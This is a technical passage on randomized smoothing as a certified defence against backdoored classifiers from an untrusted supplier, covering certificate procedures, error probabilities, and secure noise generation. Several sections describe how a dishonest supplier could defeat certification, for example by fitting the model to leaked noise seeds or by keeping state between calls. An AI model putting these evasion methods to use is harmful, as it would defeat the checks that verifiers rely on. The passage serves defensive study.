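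With the password trigger, the attacker submits an input that is already in T, so f alone would give the attacker's answer. Noise of level 0.25 moves each brightness value by about 64 of its 255 steps. After rounding to the nearest step, the lowest bits are effectively random and the secret pattern is lost. Each noisy copy is no more likely to activate the backdoor than a photograph that never had the trigger.

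A supplier gains little by enlarging each trigger point to a small ball. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost never leaves an input close to its starting point. For a digit of 784 pixels and σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical norm of 7, and the chance that its norm is below 1 is less than 10⁻⁴⁹⁰. Even if the supplier corrupted every image within distance 1 of a triggered digit, the vote at that digit would not change in practice.

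To change g's answer, the supplier has to corrupt a region that the noise often reaches. Goldwasser and Shafer object that an attacker with a particular input in mind can do this by corrupting f throughout the region around that input, without noticeably lowering average accuracy. Smoothing then returns the attacker's class at that input, and this wrong answer would have a valid certificate of stability. But if A still has a share of p_A at the clean input, the theorem rules out any trigger shorter than R, no matter how the supplier built it.

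The bank usually does not know whether someone has altered an application, so it cannot count votes at the clean version. It can instead certify the application it received, with some radius R. Because distance is symmetric, if the received application lies within R of the clean version, the clean version also lies within the certified radius, and g gives both the same answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard way to use a certificate.

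### Why the same votes cannot certify more

For a change δ longer than R, the half-space classifier from the proof gives A exactly p_A of the vote at x but less than half at x + δ. A verifier who knows only p_A cannot rule out that the supplier delivered this classifier, so any radius larger than R would be false for some f with the same votes. This holds in every direction, so the changes the verifier can certify from p_A alone form exactly a ball in the ℓ2 norm. The multi-class formula is tight in the same sense. Its worst case answers A on one side, B on the other and the remaining classes in between.

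The certificate is exact when f is a two-class linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and picks a class by the sign of the total. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged and that R equals the distance from x to its boundary, whatever the noise level. If the boundary is 0.32 away, A gets 90% of the vote at σ = 0.25 and 74% at σ = 0.5, and both give a radius of 0.32.

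Neural networks usually have curved boundaries, so g may be stable well beyond R. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) studies how much a certificate based on one kind of noise can miss. It analyses a cone-shaped boundary with noise spread evenly over a ball. For a sharp enough cone in many dimensions, the true vote share after any permitted change stays close to 100%, but the lower limit a verifier can certify from the votes falls towards zero. In tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10, widening the noise slightly increased the correct class's votes for nearly half the correctly classified images, which cannot happen where the single-noise certificate is optimal.

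Their remedy is to collect votes under several kinds of noise. The additional noise is used only to learn about f and does not change g, so accuracy stays the same. With enough kinds of noise, the certificate comes as close as desired to g's true stability, but in their general construction the number required grows exponentially with the dimension.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses just one additional distribution. In principle, one is enough for an exact two-class certificate if it covers precisely the region where f gives one of the classes, but finding that region for a neural network is very hard. The practical version instead samples shorter noise vectors, and it certified larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper also proves that the radius can grow with the square root of the number of input values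 if f is right on essentially all noise below a certain length. A hostile supplier can violate that condition, but this only makes the radius smaller. The certificate remains sound because it still covers every f that fits both sets of votes.

### A certificate for g, not for f

All these results concern g. The proof compares f's average outputs under noise centered at x and at x + δ, and doesn't use f's outputs at those exact points. *Position* (2025), a paper on how far certificates support claims about security, likewise describes smoothing as treating the model as a smoothed classifier and certifying that classifier.

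This distinction lets smoothing avoid the impossibility result for delivered models, which holds because an efficient certifier must treat a robust classifier and its backdoored version almost identically.

A smoothing verifier also treats the two models almost identically. Their vote shares must be nearly equal at any input the bank can choose, because otherwise counting votes would reveal the backdoor. Suppose A gets 99% of the votes from each model at σ = 0.25. The verifier then certifies a radius of 0.58 for each smoothed classifier, and both certificates are true. If the tampered model has a trigger of norm 0.04, its own answer can change within that radius, but the certificates cover only the smoothed classifiers. The verifier therefore doesn't need to find out which model has the backdoor.

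Goldwasser and colleagues draw the same conclusion for a model h that returns a number between −1 and 1. They replace h with its average over Gaussian noise and prove that, for any h, changing the input by δ changes the average by at most (e√2/σ)‖δ‖. This limit is much looser than the one from the half-space argument. An average of 0.8, which corresponds to a 90 to 10 vote, is certain to stay positive only for input changes up to 0.21σ, compared with 1.28σ under that argument. But the new limit applies at every input, whereas a vote always has near-ties where a small change can alter the winner.

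This guarantee is separate from the question of whether the averaged model is accurate, which does require assumptions. If the correct output is Lipschitz with constant L and the inputs are spread evenly over a region of d dimensions, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error. A buyer who doubts these assumptions can measure the averaged model's accuracy on labelled data.

The bank must then use g for its decisions. For each application it has to draw fresh noise, run f on many noisy copies and act on the majority answer. This takes longer than running f once, but far less time than issuing a certificate. Cohen and colleagues report 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet prediction from 100 noisy copies, compared with 110 seconds to certify an image. Running f directly would be faster, but the bank would lose the certificate's guarantee. The noise level must also stay the same, because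 changing it defines a different g. A certificate issued at σ = 0.25 does not apply to votes taken at σ = 0.1.

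## Running the certification and stating its error probability

The theorem turns a lower limit on p_A into a certified radius, but the verifier can only estimate p_A from a finite number of votes. Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure computes the lower limit from these votes and keeps the probability of a false certificate at or below α. The procedure relies on noise draws that are independent and that the supplier cannot predict.

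### The CERTIFY procedure

Before drawing any noise, the verifier fixes the noise level σ, the failure probability α and two numbers of votes, n₀ and n. Cohen and colleagues mostly use α = 0.001, n₀ = 100 and n = 100,000. The verifier then takes four steps:

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class, ĉ, as a guess at the top class.
2. Set those votes aside, run f on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes k for ĉ.
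3. Compute from k and n a lower limit on ĉ's true vote share.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, return ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The limit in step 3 comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). It is the vote share at which the probability of getting k or more votes out of n is exactly α. The limit exceeds the true share only if k is so high that the true share would produce k or more votes with probability at most α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to the image fingerprints that software uses to recognise copies of a picture, writes the same limit as the α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. This is the point below which the distribution has probability α, and standard statistics software can compute it.

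Suppose a verifier certifies a photograph of a stop sign with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. If f classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies as "stop", the lower limit on the true share is 98.9% and the radius is about 0.57. If the verifier knew that the true share was exactly 99%, the radius would be 0.58, so estimating the share reduces the radius by only about 0.01.

The guess in step 1 can be wrong, especially if the vote is close. But a class that is not the true winner has at most half the votes, so the limit in step 3 exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α. The procedure therefore almost always abstains after a wrong guess, so n₀ can be small.

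### Why the guess needs its own votes

Suppose f splits its votes almost evenly between "stop" and "yield", and a tiny change to the input changes which class wins. Any certificate with a noticeable radius is then false. If the verifier chooses "stop" before drawing the votes, a false certificate requires an unusually high count for "stop", which has probability at most 0.001. If the verifier instead uses the same votes to pick the class, an unusually high count for either class is enough, and the error probability can double to 0.002. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) states the general rule that the verifier must either fix the event to be certified independently of the votes or use limits that hold for all candidate events at once.

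The multi-class radius formula has the same problem, because it also needs an upper limit on the strongest rival. CERTIFY avoids it by treating all other classes as a single rival with the rest of the vote. This does not increase the error probability, but the procedure abstains whenever the top class has less than half the votes. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) instead divides α between a lower limit for the top class and an upper limit for the rival with the most votes. At σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.50 to 0.61.

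Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) object in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that dividing α by two is not enough, because the votes themselves decide which classes the verifier compares. They give a counterexample and divide α by the number of classes instead. Voráček defends dividing by two by arguing that the most-voted rival has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper limit is at least as high. This reasoning is valid if separate votes have already fixed the top class, as in CERTIFY, but it does not cover a verifier who also picks the winner from the same votes.

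ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so dividing α = 0.001 equally among them leaves only 10⁻⁶ for each. Delattre and colleagues therefore use the first n₀ votes to merge the unlikely classes into one group. This usually leaves three to five groups, and the verifier divides α by the number of groups.

### What the guarantee states

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the verifier's noise, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class ĉ and a radius R such that g returns ĉ for every input less than R away from x.

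The error probability describes the procedure before the verifier draws the noise. After the votes are counted, the certificate is either true or false, and α is not the chance that it is false. Suppose a verifier tests 10,000 inputs for a radius of 0.5, and at every one of them g's answer changes at a distance slightly less than 0.5. About 10 inputs would pass at α = 0.001, and all 10 certificates would be false. Voráček likewise notes that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about an individual estimate once it has been computed. The verifier would need to know how common such classifiers are to calculate the chance that a particular certificate is false, and has no basis for estimating this when the supplier is dishonest.

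α is also not the chance that an attack succeeds. If a certificate is false, an attacker who finds a change that flips g's answer can use that change every time.

The real error rate is often lower than α. A count can take only n + 1 values, so the Clopper–Pearson limit's error probability is usually below α. The theorem also allows for the worst classifier that fits the votes, so even if the verifier overestimates p_A, the stated radius may still be correct when f is less extreme than that classifier.

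### The ceiling on the radius

If all n votes go to ĉ, the lower limit on its share is α^(1/n), the value of p for which pⁿ = α. The bank made the same calculation after its clean run of 100,000 past applications, but here it limits the share of votes for other classes around one input, which is all the theorem requires.

No count can give a higher limit, so σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) is the largest radius that n votes can certify, even if f returns the same class everywhere. The table shows this maximum radius for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

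| Votes n, all for ĉ | Lower limit on the share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 1.09 |

Taking ten times as many votes makes the largest plausible share of dissenting votes ten times smaller. But the tail of a bell curve thins out so fast that a tenfold smaller probability lies only slightly further from the centre. Going from 100,000 votes to a million adds 0.13 to the radius. On the hardware Cohen and colleagues used, it would lengthen the certification of one ImageNet photograph from 110 seconds to about 18 minutes.

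The ceiling explains a sharp drop in their results. At σ = 0.25, their CIFAR-10 classifier was correct and certified on 25% of test images at radius 0.75, but on none at radius 1.0. If f still classifies the noisier images correctly, a verifier who needs a larger radius does better to raise σ, which raises the ceiling in proportion.

Voráček reduces the drop with a randomized version of the interval. When the true share is above α^(1/n), the ordinary limit can never be too high, so its error probability is 0 instead of the permitted α. The randomized version draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between the limits for k and k + 1 votes. This makes the error probability exactly α, and no other valid interval is tighter. For a unanimous vote the limit becomes (α/W)^(1/n), so W = 0.5 raises the ceiling on the certified radius at 100,000 votes from 0.953 to 0.959.

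As a side effect of this gain, W falls below α in one unanimous run in a thousand, which makes the limit 1 and the radius infinite. Such a certificate is false for almost any f, but the stated error probability already includes this case. The verifier must draw W only once, since redrawing it would be another way of rerunning the test.

### Many inputs

The failure probability applies to each input separately. A verifier who certifies 10,000 inputs at α = 0.001 should expect up to 10 false certificates on average and won't know which they are. An attacker with a copy of f can look for them by running many more votes on each input.

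To keep the chance of even one false certificate among 10,000 inputs to at most 0.001, the verifier can set α = 10⁻⁷ for each input. This works even if the inputs are related, because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The smaller α reduces the certified radius only slightly, because the confidence limit depends on α only through its logarithm. With 100,000 votes, the largest radius the verifier can certify falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and the radius for 99,000 agreeing votes falls by less than 0.01.

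A verifier who reports only the certified share of a test set needs a smaller correction. Cohen and colleagues derive one that subtracts an allowance for false certificates from the measured share. For 500 images, α = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, it lowers a measured share of 49% to about 48%. They found the difference negligible and left the correction out of their main results.

### Reruns and early stopping

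Repeating a failed certification until it passes invalidates the guarantee. If one run passes a false claim with probability 0.001, at least one of 1,000 independent runs passes it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A supplier who may request a new run after every refusal can exploit this. Trying four noise levels and reporting only the largest radius can similarly raise the probability of a false certificate to as much as 4α. The verifier should either report the first result or decide in advance how many runs to make and divide α among them.

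Adding votes to an inconclusive run also counts as a rerun. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), a paper on robot testing, standard tests are valid only at sample sizes chosen beforehand, and taking extra looks at the data or using the data to decide when to stop invalidates them. If a verifier recomputed the Clopper–Pearson limit after every vote, then given unlimited time the limit would always exceed the true share at some point.

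Fixing the number of votes in advance is inconvenient. As Voráček points out, the first ten of 100,000 votes may be enough to show that an input cannot be certified, and the other 99,990 are then wasted. If 100,000 votes turn out to be too few, the verifier has already used all of the allowed error probability α and cannot run another test.

His solution is a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true share, so the verifier may stop whenever the current one settles the question. The verifier can build such a sequence by recomputing the interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and allowing the check at 2ᵏ votes an error of α/(k(k + 1)). These allowances never total more than α, however long the run lasts. The largest radius the verifier can certify is slightly lower as a result.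 At σ = 0.25, it is 0.93 after 131,072 unanimous votes, compared with 0.97 if the verifier had fixed that number in advance.

Voráček's other construction uses an imaginary gambler to test whether ĉ's true share is p. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each vote, divides all of it between a bet that the vote will be for ĉ and a bet that it won't. A correct bet on ĉ pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times. If the true share is p, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At α = 0.001, the verifier can therefore rule out p as soon as the wealth reaches 1,000. After t votes, H of them for ĉ, the gambler stakes the fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) on ĉ, so the bets become more profitable as the votes give a better estimate of the true share.

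To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the verifier has to rule out that ĉ's share is 97.7% or less. If all votes go to ĉ, the betting method does this after about 460 votes. A verifier who knew in advance that the vote would be unanimous could have planned for 301 votes.

In Voráček's CIFAR-10 experiments, the betting method used 531 votes on average to decide whether an image was certifiable at radius 0.5, and the power-of-two approach, with more frequent checks, used 635. An earlier adaptive method, which tests at four preset sample sizes and divides α equally among them, used 1,976. On a retrained network, betting used 2,206 votes and the earlier method used 4,150, so the saving depends heavily on the network. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses similar betting-based limits for classifiers that return a score for each class rather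 than just a vote.

The savings are largest when the verifier wants a yes or no at one radius. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two adaptive methods that estimate the radius itself. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10,000 votes per image, the methods still used 5,883 and 7,281 votes on average.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

Sampling is the slowest part of the method. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 100,000 votes each would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Two methods from 2026 replace most of the votes with a prediction, but both weaken the guarantee.

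Park and colleagues train a second network to predict f's vote shares from the clean input. They run the full vote on a set of calibration inputs, measure how far the network overestimates the shares, and subtract a safety margin from its later predictions. One pass through this network replaces 10,000 votes. On four image collections, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary smoothing. It takes 50,000 to 100,000 inputs for the computation saved to match the computation used in preparation.

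However, their main comparison allows a total error of 0.25, averaged over inputs from the same source as the calibration set. A triggered application does not come from that source. Park and colleagues also build the predictor from f's own weights and give it the input without noise, so a password trigger that noise would have erased reaches the predictor intact.

Zargarbashi and colleagues keep the noise and allow for changed inputs. Their method runs f on one noisy copy and approves the input if f's score is above a threshold, which they set using the full certificate on a few hundred calibration inputs. Certification then takes one run of f instead of 1,950. Including the runs that determine the label, the total is 51 instead of 2,000. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the method approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. They set the threshold so that, on average, at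 most 5% of inputs would be approved even though a change had flipped the answer, and the measured rate was 2.3%.

This average covers every permitted change but not every input. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control which clean inputs arrive, and they warn that the error can exceed 5% for rare classes. A bank that fears a dishonest supplier cannot rely on this assumption, because an attacker can choose an unusual application to start from. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large datasets or passing rejected inputs to the full certificate. The second option needed 829 runs of f per image and approved 72% of images.

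### Answering at deployment

To act on an application, the bank has to estimate g's answer from new votes. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for this, PREDICT, draws n votes and compares the two classes with the most votes. It returns the leading class only if a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur with probability at most α when the two classes' true shares are equal. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes.

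The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. The certificate has a separate error probability. If the bank certifies an input and later runs PREDICT on a changed version within the certified radius, a wrong answer requires an error in at least one of the two procedures, so its probability is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The extra votes raised the share of correct answers only from 65% to 69%, because most of the abstentions at 100 votes were on images that g misclassifies.

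An attacker can make abstentions much more common. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly shorter than R can leave the top class with barely more than half the votes, so that PREDICT abstains most of the time. This can force the bank to handle many applications by hand, though it does not get the attacker a loan. The bank can guard against this by relying on a smaller radius. For two classes at σ = 0.25, the winner keeps at least 80% of the vote up to a distance of R − 0.21, and within that distance PREDICT abstains on fewer than 1% of runs with 100 votes. Using this smaller radius reduces a radius of 0.57 to 0.36.

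An attacker can also exploit near-ties by repeatedly resubmitting an application at the edge of the ball. Each call to PREDICT draws new noise and has its own chance of error, so one will eventually return a wrong answer. The bank can limit the number of attempts or choose a much smaller α for PREDICT. Repeated attempts are not a practical problem well inside the ball. With R = 0.57, the winner still has at least 86% of the vote at a distance of 0.3, so a rival has practically no chance of winning 67 votes out of 100.

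Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, tested how this randomness affects attackers who see only the final label. They ran three attacks on a voting classifier, with up to 2,000 queries for each of 200 ImageNet photographs. The successful changes were at least 30 times longer than the certified radii. Fewer votes made the attacks harder, because the attacks search for the exact boundary between two classes and the answers near it vary from call to call. But an attacker who works with the supplier has a copy of f and can estimate the votes offline, so the bank should not count on this extra protection.

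## Why the verifier must draw the noise itself

CERTIFY's bound on its failure probability holds for every base classifier f, including one that a supplier built to defeat it. But it holds only if the verifier draws the noise and counts the votes after the supplier has delivered f and someone has chosen the input x.

### The order of moves

Once f and x are fixed, the images that f assigns to class A form a fixed set, whatever shape the supplier gave it. Each noisy copy of x that the verifier draws lands in that set with probability p_A, independently of the others. The count for A therefore follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p_A, which is all that the Clopper–Pearson limit requires. The supplier can affect p_A through the design of f, but has no influence over the noise the verifier draws.

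The bank used the same binomial bound for its clean run on past loan applications, but that bound covered only applications like those of ordinary customers. In smoothing, the verifier chooses the noise distribution, and g is defined by that same distribution. A bound on the vote share therefore applies directly to g at x, and the radius theorem extends it to every point in the ball, including the one an attacker would pick.

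The supplier may know x in advance. It can then make f stable around the known test inputs and erratic everywhere else. The certificates for those inputs would be true, but the certified share of the test set would be weak evidence about how f behaves on other inputs. A verifier who wants to report that share should keep the test inputs secret until f is fixed.

The coin-toss argument also needs f to classify each noisy copy independently of the others. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give the counterexample of a classifier that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 afterwards. It passes any certification that uses fewer than a million votes, then changes its answer once deployed. f may be random, but its random choices must be independent from call to call. The verifier should therefore restart f from the same state for every copy.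 If it runs copies in batches for speed, it must ensure that f's answer on one copy cannot depend on the rest of the batch.

### A supplier who knows the noise

Suppose the supplier knows x and all the noise CERTIFY will use, 100 draws to guess the top class and 100,000 to count votes. The supplier can then build an f that returns A on exactly those 100,100 noisy images and B on everything else. Every vote goes to A, so at σ = 0.25 the verifier reports a radius of about 0.95. But fresh Gaussian noise has zero probability of producing any of those images, so the true probability of A is 0 and g returns B everywhere, including at x.

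The supplier doesn't need to know x. Pixels of an 8-bit image take only the values 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1. Given a noisy image, f can subtract each known noise vector in turn and return A if any result consists entirely of such values. The vote for A is then unanimous at every 8-bit image the verifier might choose, but the true share is again 0, because only finitely many images pass the check.

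A supplier who knows only half the draws can still get a false certificate. If f returns A on all the noisy images from those draws and on 40% of other noisy images, A gets about 70% of the count. The verifier then certifies a radius of about 0.13 for A, even though g returns B.

A supplier can learn the noise without stealing a file of it. A pseudorandom generator computes all its numbers from a short starting value, the seed, so anyone who has the seed and the verifier's program can regenerate the noise. If a verifier publishes a certification script with the seed set to 0 so that others can reproduce the results, every future supplier can compute in advance the noise that the script will use.

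### Reusing noise across inputs

Drawing noise takes time, so a verifier may want to draw it once and add the same 100,000 noise vectors to every test image. Voráček and Hein recommend this for their noise sampler, which is slower than the usual one. Reusing the noise cut their certification time from 31.7 seconds to 9.9 for a CIFAR-10 image, and from 129 seconds to 8.7 for an ImageNet photograph with 10,000 votes. *Software Reliability via Run Time Result Checking* (Wasserman and Blum, 1997) also uses stored randomness, in a checker for programs that compute linear transformations such as the Fourier transform.

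Voráček and Hein point out that certificates stay valid when images share the same noise, though their errors are no longer independent. For each image fixed before the draw, the chance of a false certificate is still at most α. For example, if f depends only on one corner pixel, which is black in all 10,000 test digits, then shared noise produces the same votes on every digit, and the certificates are either all true or all false. At α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is still at most 10, but there may now be a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 are false.

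Reusing noise becomes dangerous once someone who has seen it can choose an input, even if f was fixed before the noise was drawn. Suppose f classifies colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and first reads a 256-bit seed from the image, written as black and white patches. Each bit can occupy nearly 600 of the 150,528 brightness values, so it stays readable under noise at level 0.25. Next, f regenerates the noise from that seed and applies the subtraction check, returning A if the check succeeds and B otherwise. If the verifier's seed leaks, an attacker can submit a photograph with the seed written into it, and A gets every vote, although it would get none with fresh noise.

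Correcting α for the number of inputs does not fix this, because the attacker can choose from too many photographs. The bank should therefore draw new noise after it receives each loan application, both for certificates and for everyday decisions.

### Pseudorandom noise and secret seeds

The theorem assumes true randomness. Voráček and Hein design their procedure to assume only access to a fair coin, but the procedure needs many tosses. Adding noise to 100,000 copies of a 224 by 224 colour image takes about 15 billion noise values, which at 64 tosses per value is 120 gigabytes of random bits. In practice, verifiers draw only a seed at random and use a pseudorandom generator to produce the noise from it.

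This step removes the unconditional guarantee. A generator with a finite number of seeds can produce only a finite number of noisy copies of x. Some f returns A on all of those copies and B everywhere else, so it defeats every seed, even one drawn secretly after f was fixed. For a 256-bit seed, the list of copies would have about 10⁸² points, too many for anyone to store. The list is much shorter for seeds that people type by hand. A supplier who guesses that the verifier will use a whole number below 1,000 needs to cover only 100 million points.

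Even without a list, f might exploit a pattern in the generator's output. If f knows x, it can recover over 150,000 consecutive noise values from one noisy photograph, which may be enough to work out a weak generator's seed. A generator that passes ordinary statistical tests may still have this weakness, because those tests are designed to detect patterns that would spoil a simulation, not ones an adversary could exploit.

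A cryptographic generator offers a more suitable promise. No efficient algorithm that lacks the seed can tell its stream from true coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. This promise carries over to the certificate by a short argument. Call a run bad if the lower limit computed in CERTIFY exceeds the true vote share of the guessed class. With true randomness, a bad run has probability at most α. Suppose that for some efficient f and some x, both fixed before the seed is drawn, the generator raises this probability to α + η. Then f itself yields a test of the generator:

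1. Take a stream of bits of unknown origin and convert it into noise.
2. Run CERTIFY on f at x with this noise.
3. Answer "generator" if the run is bad, and "true coins" otherwise.

The test outputs "generator" with probability α + η on the generator's stream and at most α on true coins, so its advantage is at least η. It needs f's true vote shares to recognise a bad run, but someone could build these into the test as constants because f and x were fixed in advance. The test takes about as long to run as one certification. If no test that fast has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁴, the certificate's failure probability is at most 0.001 + 2⁻⁶⁴.

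The promise must hold even against a supplier who prepares in advance, because the generator's design is public and the supplier can spend months computing tables to store inside f. The seed must also stay secret while f is running. If f is supplied as a program and runs in the same process as the generator, it may be able to read the seed from memory. It is safer to run f on a separate machine that receives only the noisy images.

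The guarantee now depends on the existence of cryptographic generators, which nobody has proved. Theorists have long accepted proofs with a similar condition. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) introduces proofs whose reliability rests on a complexity assumption or on an idealised random function. Convincing proofs of false statements exist in such a system, but finding one is infeasible. An f that defeats every seed likewise exists, but it would be too large to deliver or too slow to run. The supplier's undetectable backdoors depend on cryptography too. The signature-based version needs one-way functions, and one can construct a secure generator from any one-way function, so that backdoor would be unavailable if secure generators did not exist.

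### Publishing the seed for an audit

A regulator or a customer of the bank may want to check a certificate without trusting the verifier. If the verifier reveals the seed afterwards, anyone with f can regenerate the noise and recount the votes. This confirms the arithmetic but does not show how the verifier chose the seed. A dishonest verifier could have tried a thousand seeds and published the one that gave the best count, or told the supplier the seed before f was built.

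The backdoors that a supplier hides in the random numbers used for training raise a similar question of trust. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier supplies those numbers, the supplier proves that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, generates them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol. The joint method also suits an audit of the noise. With an outside auditor it could run as follows:

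1. The verifier draws a secret number and publishes its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the number or find another that matches.
2. The supplier delivers f. The verifier publishes a hash of f along with the inputs, σ, α and the numbers of votes.
3. The auditor draws a random number and sends it to the verifier, who combines the two numbers bit by bit to get the seed.
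4. The verifier runs CERTIFY, publishes the result and reveals its secret number.

The published hash stops the verifier from changing its number after seeing the auditor's. The auditor cannot steer the seed either, because it chooses without knowing the verifier's number. If at least one of them draws honestly and follows the agreed order, the seed is random and the supplier could not have known it when it built f. The verifier still learns the seed before anyone else, so it might abandon a run whose result it dislikes. The parties have to treat a missing result as a refusal to certify, because starting again would be another rerun.

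Each new model or batch of inputs needs a new seed, because a supplier who has seen the published seed can build a new f to fit the noise it generates. Recounting with the old seed also adds no evidence about f, since it reproduces the same votes, including any sampling error. An auditor who wants independent evidence can run CERTIFY with noise they draw themselves.

### Coins in interactive proofs and program checking

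Interactive proofs in theoretical computer science use random questions against an untrusted party in a similar way. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a statement is true, and the verifier must be hard to fool whatever the prover does. In a standard example, the prover claims that no relabelling of the dots turns one network of dots and lines into another. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the claim is true, but if it is false, the shuffled network contains no information about the coin toss and the prover is right only half the time. The probability of ten correct answers in a row is then 1 in 1,024.

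A prover who could predict the verifier's coin flips would pass every round, like the supplier who knows the noise. If the verifier uses no randomness, the prover can work out every question beforehand and send all the answers in one message, so interaction has no advantage over a written proof.

Unlike this example, smoothing doesn't need to hide the coins from f. If f has x built in, it can subtract x from a noisy copy and recover the noise exactly. Its vote may depend on that noise, and p_A already accounts for this. The verifier only has to keep the noise unpredictable until f and x are fixed and prevent information from passing between calls to f. Interactive proofs don't need hidden coins either, since theorists have shown how to convert any protocol that uses them into one where the verifier reveals each toss immediately, provided the prover could not predict it.

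Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used random questions to test ordinary software and correct its output. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their method with a program P that should compute the remainder when a number is divided by R. A tester first establishes that P is right on most random inputs. P could still be wrong on the particular number x that a user needs, so a second procedure, the self-corrector, computes the answer for x from P's answers to random inputs. It picks a random number x₁, sets x₂ = x − x₁ with wrap-around at the end of the range, asks P for both remainders and adds them modulo R. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent result.

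Suppose P is wrong on at most a fifth of inputs. x₁ and x₂ are each uniformly random whatever x is, so a round goes wrong with probability at most two fifths, and the correct remainder tends to win the vote. With 250 rounds, a wrong remainder wins with probability below 0.001. The argument depends only on P's error rate, so it holds even if an adversary chose which inputs P gets wrong.

The self-corrector and the radius theorem both turn a fact about random inputs into a fact about one chosen input. The self-corrector achieves more, returning the right answer at every x, because the remainder of a sum follows from the remainders of its parts. No such rule connects the correct label of a photograph to the labels of other photographs. Smoothing relies instead on the overlap between the noise distributions around two inputs, so its answer is stable within a limited distance but may be wrong.

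The self-corrector's guarantee fails if the program has memory, just as a certificate's does. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone reveals anything about x, but a program that stores both can add them to recover x and then falsify the result. A separate paper by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989), *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*, addresses programs that adapt.

### Is a random certificate weaker than a deterministic one?

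A critic may object that a certificate with an error probability is not a proof. A deterministic certificate is always true if the method and its software are correct.

This is a weak objection to α itself, because a much smaller α reduces the radius only slightly. Even at α = 10⁻²⁰, 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.25 still give a certified radius of 0.83. At that α, a programming error or hardware fault is far more likely to cause a false certificate than an unlucky sample is. Deterministic methods share those risks. Voráček and Hein cite earlier studies in which numerical errors led deterministic verifiers to issue false certificates, though they add that such verifiers can be adapted to allow for the errors.

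Deterministic methods also prove less in practice. Cohen and colleagues reported that, as of 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values, and faster methods gave looser bounds. They compared smoothing with the strongest deterministic method they tested, which needs special training to make its bounds tight enough to use. On the same small architecture, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer network, which the deterministic method could not handle, smoothing did better at every radius. They attributed the difference partly to the special training, which leaves many of the network's weights at zero.

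Interactive proofs show the same tradeoff. If a verifier must never accept a false statement, any sequence of coin tosses that leads it to accept, together with the prover's answers, proves the statement. The prover can send both as a written proof, so the randomness adds nothing. An interactive verifier can check more than a written proof allows only if it tolerates some error.

The objection matters more when the certificate has to convince someone other than the person who drew the noise. Anyone can recheck a deterministic certificate without knowing how it was produced, but to trust a smoothing certificate, outsiders need to either use a protocol like the one above or rerun the certification with noise they draw themselves.

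### Removing the randomness

Voráček and Hein mention derandomized smoothing, a family of methods that resemble randomized smoothing but involve no chance, and cite a method by Levine and Feizi for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. To be sound, a deterministic method needs a finite set of altered images that neighbouring inputs largely share. Fixing 100,000 Gaussian draws would not meet this requirement, because the noisy copies of x and those of a neighbouring input would generally have no image in common. A supplier who knew the draws could then provide an f that answers A on all the copies of one input and B on all the copies of the other.

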